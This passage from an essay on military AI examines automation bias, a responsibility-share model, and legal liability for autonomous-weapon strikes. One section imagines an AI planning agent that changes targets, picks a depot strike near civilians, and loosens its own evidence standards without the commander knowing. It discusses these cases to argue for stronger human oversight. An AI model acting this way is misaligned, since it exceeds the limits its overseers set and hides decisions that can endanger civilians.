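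Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

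People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every one wrong.

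A little knowledge may therefore make people more trusting of the machine, though the differences are modest. Switching is also an imperfect sign of automation bias, because someone who switches to correct a mistake on good advice has used the machine properly.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

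The result is encouraging, but it does not show that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the public did, and were already more accurate in practice (77% against 52%). They also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The paper describes this as well-judged trust. But in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so a manufacturer's exaggerated claims might have had the same effect.

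Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include many trials in which people already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

Salatino and colleagues (2025) studied the moral decision more directly in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. They made these decisions alone, with an aggressive AI, and with a cautious AI. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's advice influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI. Yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing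 what happens, rose in those cases. People can apparently feel that they are acting and still feel less responsible for the result.

All three experiments probably apply best to new operators making quick decisions with unfamiliar software. None put real lives at stake or had officers approve hundreds of targets over several months. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, criticises most earlier work for using brief encounters and forced choices between two options. A real approver can often wait, ask for another image or choose a smaller munition.

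Long experience with a reliable system could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A cadet who is suspicious on the first day may stop checking after the software has been right 500 times. Armed forces should therefore test experienced approvers as well as new ones, and repeat the tests during long operations. They should also vary the errors they plant in the tests, so that people do not just learn to recognise the exercise.

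### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for how much a person adds. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an attack happens with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. Let *Y* be the software's classification and *Z* whether the attack happens. The human's share is then:

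Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once we know the software's recommendation. In the model, only the person can account for this remaining uncertainty. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome and 1 if it has no bearing on it.

Suppose software examines 1,000 records and marks 100 as targets. An officer approves 95, rejects five, and never sees the other 900. Attacks follow for 9.5% of the records, so *H*(*Z*) is about 0.453. Once the software's marks are known, uncertainty remains only for the marked tenth, so *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is 0.1 × 0.286, or about 0.029. The officer's share is 0.029 / 0.453, or about 6%.

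| Targets approved out of 100 | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 95 | 6% |
| 50 | 35% |

The calculation has to include the 900 records that the officer never saw. If a reviewer looked only at the 100 recommendations, *Y* would be the same for every record and could explain nothing, so the formula would give the officer a share of 100%. An approval log that lists only recommended targets can therefore hide how much the software has already determined.

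Douer and Meyer also modelled an autonomous weapon whose human partner makes the best use of its advice. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person in telling targets from non-targets, the human share fell below 20%, even though the person could always overrule it. The share was higher when the person and the machine's designers had very different judgments of how bad a mistake would be. They argue that people have a significant share only when they add something the machine lacks, such as their own source of information.

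A higher share does not always mean better supervision. An officer who tossed a coin over each recommendation would approve about half and score about 35%. A careful officer with excellent software might agree nearly every time and score close to zero, yet still stop the one strike that would have hit a school. The measure averages over many decisions and gives that strike no extra weight. It also does not account for time pressure, and it assumes that the system and its surroundings stay statistically stable, which is rarely true in war.

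It is most useful for comparing two designs, or for finding roles in which a person adds almost nothing. Douer and Meyer warn that a person in such a role can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the system fails. An approver's legal liability is a matter for the investigation after a strike, but a commander can avoid creating such a role beforehand.

### When an AI agent plans from a goal

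A person who approves recommended targets at least sees the targets. With an AI agent built on a large language model, a commander might state only a goal in plain language. The agent could then divide that goal into smaller ones, direct sensors, choose which data to trust and revise the plan as events unfold.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic discusses such systems in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) and acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces already use them for targeting. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon explicitly calls for agents in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for technology that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

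Suppose the commander from the earlier example tells an agent to stop enemy armour from crossing the river tonight. The agent sends drones to look for the column and finds that the tanks will need fuel, so it proposes a strike on a depot at the edge of a town. One sensor shows people near the depot and another does not. The agent relies on the second because it was more accurate last week. The commander intended to stop the tanks, but never considered the depot or learned about the people.

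What the commander loses depends on what they approve:

| What the person approves | What the agent still settles |
|---|---|
| Only the goal | Targets, weapons, places and times, and when to consult a human |
| The goal and a detailed plan | Later changes to the plan, unless they need new approval |
| Each strike, after seeing the evidence | Which evidence the person sees and how it resolves conflicts |

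Commanders have always left many of these choices to their staff, and this criticism does not rule that out. A staff officer who proposes striking the depot has a reason and can defend it. The officer may also realise, without being told, that the commander would not want to hit a depot with families beside it. When an AI agent makes the same proposal, nobody has formed an intention to strike the depot unless a person reviews the step and adopts it.

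Davidovic requires, at minimum, that human judgement figure in the explanation and justification of an outcome. She argues that AI agents that combine battlefield data in lethal operations cannot meet this requirement, because combining the data often determines why one target is hit and not another. In her view, testing the agents beforehand is not enough, because their plans and memory change with circumstances. She also does not think people could supervise them in real time without another AI system to interpret what the agents are doing.

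Her conclusion is convincing for an agent that can change its targets or decide how much evidence it needs. It seems too strong for one that only merges sensor tracks, provided that it displays every conflict and leaves the choice of target to people. Even then, someone has to check that it displays them all, because an officer cannot ask about a second image if nothing on the screen suggests it exists.

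A commander can check for problems by comparing the plan they approved with what the agent did. Warning signs include new kinds of target, lower confidence requirements and many changes between human approvals. It is also a warning sign if an officer can explain a strike only by reading out the agent's summary, which may not describe what actually led to the choice.

The remedy is to require new human approval whenever the agent changes the type of target, weapon, area, time or expected civilian harm, and to prevent the agent from relaxing its own evidence requirements. The agent should also keep the original sensor data, including data it did not use. If it proposes striking the depot, an officer would then have to look at both images and decide whether stopping the tanks justifies the strike.

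## After the strike: tracing the outcome to human decisions

Suppose the munition in the valley mission destroys a tractor at 21:31 and kills the farmer driving it. The wreck would look much the same whether the cause was a careless plan, a badly tested update or bad luck. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know what people intended, what they knew and what they could still have changed.

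### The records an investigator needs

Most of the evidence has to exist before anyone knows there will be an investigation. A commander who writes down the reason for an attack after learning that it killed a farmer will be tempted to make the reason sound better than it was.

| Record | What it can settle | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent, written before activation | Whether anyone had a reason for a strike at that time and place | Staff copy it from an earlier form |
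| Mission limits, as approved and as loaded | Whether the munition had the settings the commander approved | The form and the loaded file differ |
| Software version and its test results | Whether reviewers had tested this version | Somebody called an update minor |
| Sensor data, and what the operator's screen displayed | Whether a person could have recognised the tractor | The strike destroys data stored on board |
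| Warnings, including earlier false matches | Who knew about the danger | They stay with another unit or the manufacturer |
| Human actions and their times | Whether anyone could still have stopped the attack | Clocks disagree |

Accurate clocks are important. The valley operator has 20 seconds after a match to send a stop command. If the munition's clock and the operator's differ by 15 seconds, a command sent on time can look late.

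Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that the United States and the United Kingdom expect automatic recording to help investigators. It may well help, but a machine-learning system's log can show its inputs and outputs without showing why it produced those outputs. Investigators can partly address this by running the same software on the recorded data and changing one thing at a time. For example, if a munition struck a tractor, and its software no longer identifies the tractor as a target once investigators edit out the raised front loader, the loader probably triggered the strike.

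They can treat human decisions in the same way, and ask whether the strike would still have happened with the old software, a shorter mission or a more recent survey. This identifies causes, but it does not show who was at fault, because by the same test the farmer's decision to leave home was also a cause of his death.

States largely decide for themselves how to investigate, since no universal guidelines exist. Some hold a routine assessment after every strike, and they may also open safety, administrative or criminal investigations. Bo and colleagues think administrative inquiries deserve more attention for autonomous weapons, because such inquiries can examine training and procedures even when nobody has committed a war crime. Critics say armed forces favour military sources over civilian ones in their internal inquiries and treat each incident separately. Both habits would hamper an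 investigation here, because the farmer's neighbours know when people work in the fields, and a false match in another valley might be the best evidence of a fault.

### The tractor strike in three versions

In one version, the commander set the limits too wide. Reviewers had approved the munition for thirty minutes over ten square kilometres, but tired staff reused an old plan that kept it active from 18:00 to midnight over 40 square kilometres. It was harvest time, nobody had surveyed the area since the afternoon, and the operator had live video of only a small part of it. Suppose tractors entered at a rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour and the munition wrongly matched one in twenty of them, as expected from its tests. By the earlier formula, the expected number of wrong matches is 0.05 × 40 × 6 × 0.05, or 0.6, which means a 45% chance of at least one. Within the reviewers' limits,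 the chance would have been 1.2%.

The munition worked as claimed. The connection between intent and consequences failed when the commander approved the plan, because the reason for the attack, an armoured column in the valley, did not apply to most of the area the plan covered or to most of the evening. The commander is responsible for that, as are the staff who prepared the plan and any superior who knew that units were ignoring the reviewers' limits.

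In another version, everyone kept to the one-page authorisation, but the munition had a fault that testing should have found. Two weeks earlier, engineers had updated its software to recognise a new type of troop carrier. Officials approved the update as minor after replaying old recordings, none of which included a tractor with a raised front loader. When such a tractor drove into the search area, the software labelled it a troop carrier. The operator saw a blurred heat image under that label and let the attack continue.

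After the strike, testers find that the new software wrongly matches 30% of such tractors. Ten independent trials with these tractors would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.7^10). The connection between intent and outcome failed before the mission began, because the commander and the operator had a good reason to attack troop carriers but were wrong about what the munition would treat as one. The officials who approved the update and whoever chose the tests are the first to answer for this. To judge the operator fairly, investigators could show the same image and label to a dozen other operators for 20 seconds. If most of them also let the attack continue, the display or the training is a better explanation than one person's carelessness.

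In the last version, the munition correctly matches a tank and begins its dive. Five seconds before impact, a tractor drives out of a disused railway tunnel and is hit instead. The tunnel was not on any map, and residents had reopened it only that evening. A stop command can take up to 20 seconds to work.

Here the connection between intent and outcome held as far as anyone could reasonably have ensured. The commander had a reason to strike that tank at that moment and had looked for civilians beforehand. The commander still owes the family an explanation, but nobody deserves blame. But investigators should scrutinize this conclusion, because people who failed to look will also say that nobody could have known. If a neighbouring unit reported the tunnel a week earlier, somebody failed to pass the warning on. After this strike, civilians coming out of that tunnel are a foreseeable risk for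 the next mission.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A person can be at fault without having committed a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 30 sets out the general rule on the mental state required for guilt. The person must have meant to engage in the conduct, and must have either meant to cause the consequence or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The article defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way.

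Someone who programs a munition to hunt farmers clearly meets this standard. According to Bo and colleagues, a user who is practically certain that an attack will hit civilians also meets it. The commander of the overlong harvest mission is a harder case, because a 45% chance of a wrong match is a serious risk but far from practical certainty.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A reckless person foresees that their conduct may cause the forbidden result and takes an unjustifiable risk anyway. Additional Protocol I covers attacks on civilians that are committed "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. Under the ICRC's commentary, that word includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and international tribunals have agreed.

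*Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) explains how the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have reached this result in its 2003 *Galić* judgment. The tribunal required intent for the act of attacking but accepted recklessness about whether the people attacked were civilians. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which define each offence in detail, require intent for both. Many scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness. Others think the word "intentionally" might still cover a user who foresees the harm and accepts it, a state of mind that civil-law systems call *dolus eventualis*. The harvest commander could therefore be guilty under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

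Much would also depend on whether the commander had seen the 45% figure. A commander who never asked for it may only have been negligent. Negligence is not enough for this crime under either treaty, although some national laws and military disciplinary rules punish it. This creates a bad incentive, because it can be legally safer not to calculate the risk. The problem is partly remedied if the user departed from the reviewers' limits, because a prosecutor can use that as evidence of what the user knew or intended.

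The faulty update is even less likely to lead to a conviction. Gaeta argues that the user performs the act of attacking even when the weapon fails, so the attack still has a human author. But the commander and operator honestly believed that they were attacking a troop carrier. The engineers usually work in peacetime, with no link to a particular conflict. The ICC's rule on aiding a crime covers people who act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and engineers who skip a test to meet a deadline have no such purpose.

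Suppose instead that the operator recognised the tractor in time and did nothing. The law is unsettled on whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing one. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

### Commanders and states

A commander can also be guilty because of what subordinates did. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if two further conditions hold:

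- the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for investigation.

The "should have known" standard of command responsibility is much lower than intent, but the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime, so it cannot fill every gap. Nearly all scholars agree that a munition is not a subordinate. If the operator committed no crime when the faulty software attacked the tractor, the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

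Some lawyers think a commander could be negligent for not installing an available update that would make a weapon more accurate. The tractor strike shows that installing an update can also be dangerous, so the commander's duty should be to find out what an update changes before relying on it.

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. This generally does not depend on any one person's intent. Armed forces are organs of the state, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. Gaeta therefore attributes unintended strikes by autonomous weapons to the state. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin thinks the link to human conduct may be too weak for attribution when no operator can intervene after launch. Gaeta's view is more convincing because a member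 of the armed forces still chose to use the weapon.

Claimants must still show that the state broke a rule, and a person's state of mind can matter again here. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and approach a military base. The base's defence system flags them as a threat, and the villagers do not respond to warnings. In one variant, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm the threat, and the commander orders the attack. She argues that this honest and reasonable mistake may not violate the principle of distinction if nobody could feasibly have done more. In the other, the system fires without a human check. She considers this a breach for which the state is responsible, because its commander chose to use the system.

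Gaeta disagrees about honest mistakes. She thinks an attack on civilians can break the law however reasonable the error was, so the strike on the tractor was itself a breach, even though a faulty update caused it. Pacholska might look instead to the weapons review, since she thinks an overlooked design failure could make a state responsible under Article 36. She distinguishes this from a simple mechanical malfunction, which states can usually excuse as *force majeure*, an event beyond their control. Gaeta doubts that states could easily meet the strict conditions for that excuse.

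In the tunnel case, both would probably find no breach. The attack was on the tank, and the law judges incidental harm by what the attacker expected. The state may still pay the family, but payment proves little about whether it broke the law, because governments often compensate victims without admitting responsibility.

### When the ethical and legal answers differ

| Case | Was intent connected to the outcome? | Likely legal result |
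|---|---|---|
| A commander picks out a farmer and has a munition kill him | Yes, very closely | War crime |
| Six-hour mission over harvest fields | No, because the plan was too broad | State responsible; the commander's guilt depends on the recklessness dispute |
| Faulty update | No, because users misunderstood the weapon | Probably no crime, but the state may be responsible |
| Tractor leaves an unknown tunnel | Yes, as far as anyone could ensure | Probably no breach |
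| Munition strikes a retreating tank two days after launch | No, if nobody had a reason for that strike | Can be lawful |

The deliberate killing of the farmer shows that a clear connection between intent and outcome does not make a commander innocent. It makes the crime easier to prove, because the result is exactly what the commander wanted. In the reverse case, the retreating tank, nobody could explain why the crew had to die that afternoon, yet an investigator who looks only for illegality would close the file.

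It would therefore help if investigators reported both whether anyone broke the law and whether human intent stayed connected to the consequences. If they can only look for crimes, they will tend to classify the faulty update as an accident, and the people who approved it may never learn what they did wrong.

### Heller and Bo on the accountability gap

Heller thinks critics exaggerate how much autonomous weapons add to the problem. No court can convict a soldier of a war crime for attacking an ambulance that the soldier honestly believed was an enemy tank, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The same is true if an unexpected wind carries bombs from a military base into a civilian area. So a gap in criminal liability counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than soldiers do, and Heller expects them to eventually make fewer.

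He also doubts that the number of people involved will protect the guilty. Each additional person might have known about the danger, and orders and programming leave traces in the machine. A court can also convict a commander without naming the person who committed the crime. In the *Orić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control.

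Heller gives the example of a weapon that mistakes police officers for soldiers. The officer who activated the weapon did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer did, and Heller says the programmer could be guilty of aiding and abetting. That seems optimistic for a trial at the ICC, where the prosecutor would have to show that the programmer acted in order to facilitate a crime, not just that the programmer knew about the flaw.

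Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the law already leaves many wartime mistakes unpunished, but argues against treating this as inevitable. Her main objection is to comparing human error with machine error. People label the training data and decide which patterns of behaviour look suspicious, and software then shapes what officers see and which targets they consider. A strike may go wrong because several of these steps fail together, so it makes little sense to classify the failure as either human or machine error. There are also no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machine's.

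Bo also describes a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. The operator who accepted the label on the tractor may have made one. Bo expects criminal law to focus more on failures of supervision and on the risks people could foresee.

The strike on the school in Minab seems to fit her description. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an openly partisan newsletter piece, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. If so, asking whether a human or a machine made the mistake would miss most of what happened.

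Heller argues persuasively that honest mistakes escape punishment with or without autonomy. But his expectation that machines will make fewer of them still needs evidence, and Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found none for the Pentagon's AI targeting. The comparison also leaves out whether anyone can explain the mistake, which matters under the ethical standard. The soldier who fired at the ambulance can describe what he saw and why he took it for a tank, but after a strike by an autonomous munition, there may be no one who ever held a belief about the vehicle.

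Bo gives the better account of how such strikes go wrong, but if responsibility belongs to a whole system of people and machines, as in her approach, each person can blame the rest of the system. Investigators would still have to determine who should have run which test, and when. Heller (2025) replied to Bo and his other critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Court decisions could not settle the argument, because when Bo wrote, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system.

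### Accountability, or someone to blame?

Investigators can get a name from a signed authorisation, and an institution under pressure may be content with that. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which pilots were still held responsible even though automation had taken over more of the flying. Gaeta describes the conviction of a Tesla driver whose car killed two people near Los Angeles in 2019 while on Autopilot. That verdict may be fair, because the driver was supposed to stay alert. But always blaming the nearest human would also mean blaming people who had no real chance to intervene.

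The ICRC's standard could make this worse. If every strike must be traceable to a user's intent, an armed force might obtain a signature for each one and treat the matter as settled. In the case of the faulty update, that would put the blame on a commander who followed every instruction and an operator who had 20 seconds to decide and saw a misleading label.

The remedy is for investigators to compare what each person is blamed for with what that person could have known and changed. The harvest commander could have asked for a survey, shortened the mission or refused the plan, so blaming the commander is reasonable. The operator misled by the update had only a blurred image as grounds for overruling the software. The officials who approved that update had two weeks and could have ordered ten more trials. If the person with the most blame had the least power to prevent the strike, investigators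 should look further up the chain of decisions.

Used in this way, the standard helps accountability, mainly because it requires people to state their reasons and limits before the outcome is known. It also applies to people who will probably never be convicted of a crime, such as the officials who called the update minor. It helps much less if the armed force alone holds the records and decides whether to release them. External investigators usually depend on the state's willingness to share its evidence, unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council.

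Hudson points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause after the tractor strike would preserve evidence and reduce the risk of another such strike. Until somebody finds the fault, every other munition with the same update is likely to mistake the same kind of tractor for a troop carrier.
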